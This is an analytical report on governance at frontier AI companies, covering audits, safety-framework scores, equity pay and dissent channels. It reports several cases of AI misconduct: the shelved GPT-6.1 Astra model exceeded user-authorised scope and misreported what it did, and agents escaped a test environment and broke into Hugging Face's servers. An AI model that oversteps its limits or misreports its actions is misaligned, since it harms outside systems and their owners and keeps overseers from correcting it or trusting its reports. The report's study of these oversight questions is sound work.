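Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper, and their findings stay current longer. An auditor could take OpenAI's last ten major releases and check whether the Safety Advisory Group had the full test results, whether the chief executive waited for its advice, and how often he did not follow it. She would need little expertise in machine learning, but she could not tell from this whether the tests were any good.

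How often to audit depends on what is being audited. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases, all of them already in use. Companies could instead audit every quarter, do quick reviews when something changes, or check some controls continuously. These options would interrupt developers and safety staff more often, because they have to answer the auditors' questions.

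The auditor's access matters at least as much. With only policies and organisation charts, she could confirm that a safety committee exists. Internal reports and interviews would help her find out whether anyone listens to it, and she would need evaluation results, logs and perhaps code to judge the tests. Each increase in access gives better assurance but puts more secrets at risk. A company could limit that risk by granting access in tiers, for a fixed period, or only inside a secure room.

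Auditors employed by the company are easier to trust with secrets than an outside firm but may be less independent. One compromise is an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Schuett that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. An auditor can only inform the board, which then has to act on the findings.

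Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that they are managing the most serious risks adequately. They can choose who does this, and the code doesn't require an audit unit.

### What twelve companies have put in writing

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. They published their reasoning and the passages they relied on for each of the 780 scores, so that readers can challenge the scoring.

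Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%.

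Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Board oversight was assessed separately. Stelling and colleagues could not tell who had the final decision or a veto in most of the frameworks, and they found phrases such as "may consider" used for steps as serious as pausing development.

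These scores measure only what a company's framework says. A company with a capable audit department would score zero if its framework never mentioned the department, and a company would score well for describing an excellent department that it then ignored. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that they recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

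The results also depend on the choice of criteria, which follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped to write the new study. Someone who thought aviation a poor model for AI would choose different criteria. Even so, the zeros for audit are informative. Internal audit is standard in listed companies and needs no advance in AI research, so the immaturity of the science does not explain why the frameworks omit it.

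### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). It had done worse than its predecessor at keeping within the scope that users had authorised and at accurately reporting what it had done during a task (Kanchwala (2026), *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*). It had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

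These faults were especially worrying given what OpenAI's models could do by then. On 1 September the company had rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. A model with these abilities that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions could do serious damage before anyone noticed.

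The decision does show that OpenAI's process can stop a launch. The company gave up a planned release because safety staff found a problem, which is evidence that such reviews are not purely for show.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is much weaker evidence that anyone could stop a release the chief executive wanted. The company announced the decision through Jain, a member of management, and did not present it as a veto by the Safety and Security Committee. Management also had commercial reasons to delay, because businesses don't want software that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did, and it faced political pressure. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time when companies faced new demands to answer for misuse of their models.

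A refusal like this is only weak evidence of an independent check. Suppose an independent reviewer would have rejected the model 95% of the time, and a management concerned only with customers and reputation 80% of the time. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before the refusal should then put the chance of an independent check at about 54% (0.95 ÷ 1.75). These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the safe decision is also the self-interested one. A refusal of a profitable model that the chief executive was eager to launch would be far more informative. So would a count of all the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and how many the leadership followed, which an internal auditor could compile.

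A check on public release also comes late. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal testing, eWeek reported. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company's earlier *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a decision point before release and raise the same questions about who approves the documents and who can reject them.

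Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. The US government had already tried to influence an earlier release. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer.

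## How pay and ownership affect judgement inside AI companies

The people who build, test and decide when to release a frontier model usually own shares in the company that will sell it. Their managers may also judge them mainly by what they finish. Both incentives can change how much checking an honest person thinks a model needs.

### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, argued that most jobs combine several tasks, and that a stronger reward for a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from one that is not. They offered this as an explanation for why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff who respond strongly to bonuses.

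Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and has no preference between shipping new features and checking them for safety problems. On a flat salary, she follows her manager's wishes and spends 30 hours on shipping and 10 on checks. The company then offers her $20 extra for each hour of shipping but nothing for checks, because a careful check that finds no problem looks much like a careless one. Since she doesn't mind which task she does, she moves all ten hours to shipping, as she would have for a bonus of $1 an hour.

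This result assumes that checking and shipping are perfect substitutes for her, meaning that only her total hours tire her and she finds neither task more satisfying. An engineer who cares about safety would respond less to a bonus. If the *h*th weekly hour of checking is worth 50 − 5*h* dollars more to her than an hour of shipping, she does ten hours of checks with no bonus, six with a $20 bonus and none with a $50 bonus.

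The company should therefore set the bonus with the lost checks in mind. When it can measure only shipping, a simplified version of the model's formula for the best hourly bonus is

(*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *R*).

*B*₁ is the value to the company of an extra hour of shipping, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour of checking, and *k* is the number of hours of checking lost for each hour of shipping gained. *R* is larger when the measure is noisy and the employee dislikes uncertain pay. Say an hour of shipping is worth $200 and an hour of checking $300. If her total hours are fixed, *k* is 1, the top line is $200 − $300 = −$100, and any bonus does harm. If the bonus also persuades her to work longer, so that *k* is a half, the top line is $200 − $150 = $50. The company should then pay a bonus of at most $50 per hour of shipping, even though that hour is worth $200.

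One remedy is to weaken or drop the bonus, though staff would then put less effort into shipping. Another is to split the job, paying strong bonuses to people whose output is easy to measure and a salary to those who do the checking. A company could also measure the checks better, for instance by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many the checkers find. Checkers might then become good mainly at finding planted flaws.

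AI companies already employ separate safety staff. But if those staff own the same shares as everyone else, they still have much the same financial interest in a launch.

### How AI companies pay their staff

Much of the pay is equity, a stake in the company. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share later. Both normally vest, so employees earn them in instalments by staying. New recruits often wait for the first instalment, and anyone dismissed before then leaves with no shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI abolished this waiting period in December 2025 so that recruits could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived.

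At Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei each earn a salary of $1.4 million. The equity each received this year would be worth about $505 million if the company were valued at $2 trillion, nearly twice its value at the offering price, according to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. The restricted stock units pay out every quarter for several years, as long as the Amodeis stay. About 5,300 other employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity when the shares began trading, an average of about $44 million each, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. Early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

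OpenAI has not listed its shares, and Garfinkle reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) that it will not do so this year. Its staff mostly cash out their shares through sales that the company organises. These sales came to $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in 2025 and about $7 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Outside investors bought the shares in earlier rounds, but OpenAI bought them itself in 2026.

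Lock-ups usually make insiders wait to sell their shares after a listing, so that a flood of sales doesn't depress the price. Anthropic's lock-up is staggered. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that directors, officers and current and former staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, with further batches available from 15 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that first-day sales were capped at 10% of that group's locked-up holdings, which would leave them with at least 90%.

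Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, according to a calculation from the prospectus in Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That was only about 1.4% of the holdings Gerut reports. A 1% fall from the offering price would still cost each founder roughly $190 million on paper, more than a hundred times Dario Amodei's salary.

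### What unsold shares add to the cost of caution

What an employee risks by objecting depends on whether her shares have vested and whether she can sell them.

| State of her shares | If the company dismisses her | If the share price falls |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet vested | She normally loses them | Her future pay shrinks |
| Vested, company unlisted | She keeps them, but may have to wait for a sale the company organises | She may be unable to sell first |
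| Vested, under lock-up | She keeps them and can sell when the lock-up ends | She cannot sell first |
| Already sold | No effect | No effect |

A safety reviewer might hold $5 million in unsold shares and think that delaying a model by a month would lower the share price by 3%. Recommending the delay would then cost her $150,000 on paper. A colleague who had sold all their shares would lose nothing by making the same recommendation. If the delay also pushed back a planned share sale, the reviewer might have to postpone buying a house.

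Speaking publicly carries a similar cost, which colleagues share. On Compton's figures, criticism that took 1% off Anthropic's share price would cost its staff about $2.3 billion in total. Even an employee with no shares might hesitate to impose that loss on her colleagues.

Equity has much less effect on ordinary work. An engineer's extra hour of shipping or checking hardly moves the share price of a trillion-dollar company, so the multitask problem in her weekly work is more likely to come from appraisals, promotions and launch deadlines. Shares most affect the few decisions big enough for investors to notice, and the leaders who make them.

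### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had directly used equity to discourage criticism. Departing employees received an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all the vested equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

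Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He kept the equity.

According to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity, including the power to exclude them from share sales. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely.

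OpenAI never cancelled any equity, but the threat to do so may still have worked. If everyone who leaves signs and stays silent, the company has no reason to cancel anything.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promises not to criticise it, except where it had made the same promise in return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A LessWrong discussion, *openai fallout*, suggested that some prominent safety researchers might never have received the message, since anyone still under the old terms could not say so. The following month, CNBC reported that OpenAI would give former staff the same access to share sales as current staff, and the 2026 buyback included former employees.

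Anthropic also changed its terms that summer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company had never tied vested equity to silence, but had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and was removing them.

An unlisted company decides when its employees can sell their shares. It largely loses that power once it lists and the lock-up ends, because a former employee can then sell her vested shares on the open market, whatever she says about the company.

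### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, is an example of an employer that very strongly rewarded the measurable part of a job. It set branch staff sales targets for accounts, cards and other products, and for years aimed to sell eight products per household. Managers could count sales every day but had no comparable daily measure of whether customers wanted the products.

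Staff met the targets partly by opening accounts without customers' permission. The bank later estimated that they might have opened as many as 3.5 million such accounts between 2009 and 2016. It dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practice, and in September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. An investigation for the bank's independent directors found that both bonuses and fear of dismissal for missing targets had contributed. It also found that the branch division's own risk officer, the person best placed to object, reported to the executive who ran the division and set the targets.

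The bank abolished product sales targets that autumn. Its board also cancelled or took back more than $130 million of pay from the chief executive, John Stumpf, and the head of the branch division, Carrie Tolstedt. The board already had the power to cancel executives' unvested shares during the fraud, but that power did not prevent it.

As far as their published terms show, AI developers don't pay staff per product, so the closer parallel is a team whose appraisals depend on meeting launch dates. A skipped safety test is also harder to detect than a fake bank account, which a customer may eventually notice on a statement.

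### Deferred pay and clawback in banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted bankers to lose money if their decisions turned out badly years later. Deferral means delaying part of a bonus for several years so the bank can cancel it if problems emerge. Clawback means taking back money already paid. British rules allow clawback for at least seven years after an award. In October 2025 the regulators shortened the longest deferral periods for senior bankers from eight years to four.

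Experiments suggest that these tools affect behaviour but have side effects. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, gave Indian loan officers real past loan applications to assess under different pay schemes. Officers paid for good lending decisions examined the applications more carefully, but delaying the payment by three months weakened that effect. Deferral can therefore weaken the incentive for good judgement as well as the temptation to cut corners. In a Bank of England laboratory study, *How Do Bonus Cap and Clawback Affect Risk and Effort Choice?* (2018), Harris, Mercieca and colleagues found that the threat of losing a bonus reduced risk-taking, but less so when participants had to reach a performance target to get any bonus.

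In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (2015), Chan, Chen and colleagues studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawback for misstated accounts. They found that these companies manipulated their accounting figures less but did more to raise short-term profits in other ways, such as cutting research spending. The multitask model predicts this, since the companies had penalised only one way of making results look better. Evidence from the banking rules is harder to interpret, because those rules were introduced alongside higher capital requirements and new rules on personal responsibility.

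A lock-up is a much weaker tool than deferral with clawback, because it delays the sale of shares but does not let anyone cancel them for misconduct. Nasdaq requires listed companies to recover executives' pay after an accounting correction, but only pay that depended on financial results or the share price. The rule does not cover restricted stock that vests simply because an executive stays at the company.

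An AI company could cancel an executive's deferred pay if the executive hid test results or bypassed a required review. It would have to define the grounds narrowly and give the decision to someone other than the executives involved, because pay terms like these can also be used to penalise criticism. OpenAI's exit terms, which were a kind of clawback, did so.

### Pay that depends on safety

The nearest example at a large AI company is Microsoft's bonus policy on cybersecurity. After serious breaches by foreign hackers, the company made security performance count for a third of the individual part of its senior leaders' bonuses from July 2024. The board's pay committee judges each leader's security performance, which avoids relying entirely on a crude count but gives the committee a lot of discretion. The policy covers the security of Microsoft's products generally, not the dangers of AI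 models.

The reported terms for leaders of frontier developers contain nothing equivalent. Some of the Amodeis' new equity depends on their staying and some on the share offering, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). Gerut reports that SpaceX's two large awards to Elon Musk both depend on the company's market value. One also depends on a human colony on Mars, and the other on data centres in space.

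A safety bonus would have its own multitask problem. If executives earned more when testers found fewer dangerous abilities, they would have a reason to want weaker tests. Paying for completed reviews or promptly reported incidents would be safer, though people could still do the reviews badly.

### Whether owners are more careful

Shareholding could also make staff more cautious, because a disaster would destroy much of their wealth. The reviewer with $5 million in shares would lose $2.5 million if a rushed release halved the price. If she puts the chance of that at 2%, her expected loss is $50,000, less than the $150,000 a delay would cost her. At 10%, it is $250,000, so her shares give her a reason to favour a delay.

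Her calculation leaves out most of the harm to everyone else. A release that did $100 billion of damage to the public could not cost her more than the $5 million she holds. Her calculation also assumes that she still owns the shares when things go wrong. Falling share prices at other companies give staff a reason to sell early. Pau pointed out in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in the chipmaker Cerebras dropped sharply in the six months after its listing. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that Anthropic had considered making ordinary employees sell on schedules set in advance. This would limit trading on inside information, but it would also reduce employees' stake in what happened later.

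Evidence from banking gives little support to the view that aligning executives' pay with shareholders' interests improves their judgement. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks with closer alignment did no better in the crisis, and some evidence that they did worse. Their chief executives lost heavily, so they probably misjudged the risk rather than knowingly gambling. At Wells Fargo, Senator Elizabeth Warren calculated that Stumpf's holdings gained about $200 million in value during the years when employees were opening false accounts.

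Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges are not legally binding. The pledges weaken the founders' personal motive to raise the stock's value, but a donor may also want the gift to be as large as possible. The company's trustees hold no shares, so they avoid this problem more completely.

Wealth can also make it easier to object, since people who have sold enough shares no longer need the job. In June 2026, Wilson reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. But employees who leave usually give up their unvested shares, and companies can keep granting more. Some employees will also wait for a better price. In an early 2026 share sale, Anthropic's staff sold less than investors had wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for the listing.

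In November 2023, when OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned, many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. His dismissal put that sale in doubt. Nobody can tell how many signed for that reason, since loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's poor explanation and pressure from colleagues also gave them reasons to sign. But employees with more savings could more easily have waited for a better explanation before deciding.

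## How staff can object inside the organisation

An employee who thinks her company is making a dangerous mistake can leave, object or keep quiet. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and trying to change the organisation from within "voice". Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave, which gives them more reason to object first.

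### How exit and voice affect each other

Staff objections get much of their force from the possibility that staff will resign, because managers listen to people they would struggle to replace. But Hirschman pointed out that objections can also weaken when it is easy to leave, because the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained, often leave first. Suppose 8 of the 20 people on a safety team want to delay a model. If six of them resign, two of the remaining 14 want a delay, so support falls from 40% to 14% even though nobody has changed their mind.

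Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who went to Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

Leaving an organisation also doesn't protect people from its mistakes when those mistakes affect everyone. A researcher who leaves an AI company is still affected by what it builds. That can be a good reason to stay and argue, but it can also keep people there too long, as Hirschman thought had happened with American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. President Johnson's circle tolerated a few known doubters, whose objections were so predictable that they were easy to discount.

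### The parts of a dissent channel

A dissent channel is a set procedure by which staff can object to a decision and get an answer from someone other than their manager. Its rules must specify who may use it. If only permanent employees can, a contractor who ran the crucial test may have nobody to take an objection to. The rules must also assign objections to someone who has the authority to act on them and no stake in the answer.

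Staff need a reply to their objection while the decision can still be changed. A reply within 60 days is little use if a model is due for release in three weeks, so an AI company would need a faster route for urgent cases or a way to pause the release. Requiring a written reply makes the decision-maker give reasons and leaves a record for any later investigation. An appeal lets someone more senior or more independent check those reasons.

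Protection for staff who object has to cover more than dismissal, because a manager can also punish them with dull assignments or a slightly worse appraisal. Anonymity may not help much in a small team. If only five people have seen a test result, their manager can probably guess who complained about it.

Published statistics let outsiders see whether anyone uses the channel and what happens when they do. A count of zero is hard to interpret, since the company might have no problems or a frightened staff. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from a large operator of corporate hotlines and found that American companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent trouble, since well-run companies may simply attract more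 reports, but it suggests that a high count is not a bad sign in itself.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets its staff object at two stages. Before a decision, an employee who works on a document can refuse to agree to it and explain why, and managers must respond in writing. After a decision, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion".

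A panel of three then studies the objection. One member normally comes from a list the objector proposes, which makes it harder for managers to fill the panel with allies. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and gives written reasons. The objector can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official. The agency publishes a short summary of the outcome and can release the case file if the objector wants it to.

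Staff file only a handful of these opinions each year. One of the best known came from Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In July 2013 he argued that the plant did not meet the earthquake requirements of its licence, given what geologists had learned about nearby faults, and that it should shut down until its owner showed it was safe. The panel and the senior manager disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck got a detailed answer from people outside his chain of command, and the public could read it. But the process took 14 months, and the plant kept running throughout.

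The procedure has not removed the fear of reprisal. In a 2018 internal study by the agency, some employees who had filed objections reported worse appraisals or exclusion from work afterwards. Such reports can't establish whether the objections caused the treatment, but they may discourage colleagues either way. In 2016, seven of the agency's electrical engineers instead used a petition process meant for the public to ask the agency to make plants fix an electrical flaw or shut down.

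### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many diplomats opposed the Vietnam War. The department's American employees can use it to challenge foreign policy, but not to complain about personnel matters or fraud. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers, who share them with the department's leaders. The rules call for an acknowledgement within two working days and a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60. They forbid reprisals but provide no independent panel like the nuclear regulator's.

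By one count, diplomats sent 123 messages through the US State Department's Dissent Channel in its first 40 years, or about three a year. In 2016, 51 officials signed a message calling for military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy did not change. In 2017, about 1,000 signed one objecting to President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go", although the department's rules protected them.

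On 13 July 2021, about two dozen staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urged a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read their message and replied. Kabul fell 33 days after they sent it. The US government was already preparing some evacuation flights, so it is hard to say how much the warning changed.

Dissent has also damaged diplomats' careers. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, sent Washington his staff's protest against American silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration removed him from the post. The historian Hannah Gurman argued in *The Other Plumbers Unit* (2011) that the State Department used its Dissent Channel largely to contain dissent and discourage leaks. The department does not routinely publish the messages or its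 replies, so her argument is hard to test on recent cases.

### Speak-up policies at AI companies

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) in October of that year, after the dispute over its exit agreements. It had opened an anonymous hotline earlier in the year, according to OpenAI (2026). The policy's examples of AI safety concerns were all breaches of laws, regulations or company rules. A researcher who thought a test was too weak, but couldn't name a rule it broke, might have wondered whether the policy covered her concern.

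OpenAI's revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats safety concerns separately from misconduct. It asks staff to raise safety concerns that discussion with colleagues has not resolved. It also counts subtle punishment, such as deliberately isolating someone, as retaliation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". To prove retaliation, an objector given a poor appraisal would therefore have to show that the appraisal was not honest. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers in AI, called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies. The group also cautions that internal policies may not give staff rights they can enforce.

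Anthropic has also published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also one of the two people who decided on releases. Reports about the officer could go to the board. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety. Its staff can use the reporting channels in Google's general Code of Conduct, which forbids retaliation.

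The Future of Life Institute also asked the companies about their policies in 2025. All three said they accepted anonymous reports and could investigate senior managers without management's approval. The table's middle four rows come from their answers, which predate OpenAI's revision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | Google's general code only |
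| Covers safety concerns that break no rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers misleading outsiders about AI abilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sets out how to investigate retaliation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Promises remedies such as reinstatement | No | No | No |
| Publishes figures on use | None known | None known | None known |

OpenAI also reported having no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. Google described its timeframes to the institute.

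Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell whether these channels work. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, called for companies to publish how often staff use their channels and how the cases end. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to doing so. Transformer also criticised OpenAI for running reports through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. OpenAI told the institute that staff could also go to a board member or an outside party. AIWI says that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy.

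These policies are also designed mainly for investigating wrongdoing. A researcher who thinks a model needs three more weeks of testing may not be accusing anyone, and she needs a technical answer from someone competent and independent. None of the three companies is known to offer a panel like the nuclear regulator's, which includes a member proposed by the objector and issues a written decision that she can appeal.

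### Channels for the staff of AI regulators

Staff at the public bodies that test and regulate AI can have the same problem. An evaluator at a government testing centre might find a model more dangerous than it appears in the final report, while her managers worry about losing the developer's cooperation.

Government staff who work on AI can object through routes open to officials generally. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants, so they can tell a nominated officer about a breach of the Civil Service Code, which requires objective, evidence-based advice. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they can go to the independent Civil Service Commission. Officials at the EU AI Office can ask a superior to confirm a questionable order in writing. If the superior confirms it, they must normally carry it out unless it is clearly illegal. US government staff who test AI can go to their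 department's inspector general or to Congress.

These routes mostly deal with misconduct or improper orders. None of the three bodies is known to have a published procedure for technical disagreements about AI models. The nuclear regulator's procedure could be adapted fairly easily, since testing centres already employ people who could sit on a panel. Publishing the case files would be harder because the developers' information is secret.

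### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and did "cross-company work" on its commitments to make sure advanced AI can still be monitored. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

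On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three staff members for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

The researchers replied on 8 October in a four-page open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), relaying TechCrunch). They denied wrongdoing in their contact with METR, and denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to The Information, a news site. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal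 to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors, and that the dismissal had already made former colleagues afraid to speak.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects separate accounts of the dismissal from Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never did. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

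OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the three researchers had disclosed. It said it did not dismiss people for raising concerns, and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not disclose the violations or link the dismissals to METR.

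Later that month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the case (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. As of early December, no reply from OpenAI is publicly known. Casar had already called the company's answer to an earlier letter about the Hugging Face break-in "insufficient" (Office of Rep. Casar).

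Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited their handling of information as the reason. They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company, whether the researchers broke its rules, and whether their safety work influenced the decision. Outsiders don't know what the messages to Greenblatt contained. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy.

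OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document he shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He also said that human resources had formally warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security (thezvi's *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Two such cases could reflect consistent enforcement of secrecy rules or a habit of using those rules against critics.

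A company whose models can break into other people's computers has good reason to enforce its secrecy rules. But if it gives no specific reasons for a dismissal, the remaining staff can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, and the cautious ones may avoid them all. This could happen even if every accusation against the three dismissed staff is true. OpenAI could reduce the problem without publishing secrets by giving dismissed staff written reasons and letting someone outside management review them. The Safety and Security Committee could do the review, but no findings from it or the letter's other two recipients are public.

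Taking a concern to an outside group is also risky. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Staff who want legal protection therefore depend heavily on internal channels and government agencies.

The House Democrats also wrote, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If that is right, the employees were able to object, but the people who answered them were responsible for the schedule. A right of appeal might have let them take the warning to a board committee before the break-in.

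### Resigning in public

Staff who give up on internal channels can resign and explain why. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left and posted a two-page letter on X, the same week that others left OpenAI and xAI (Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026)). Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September.

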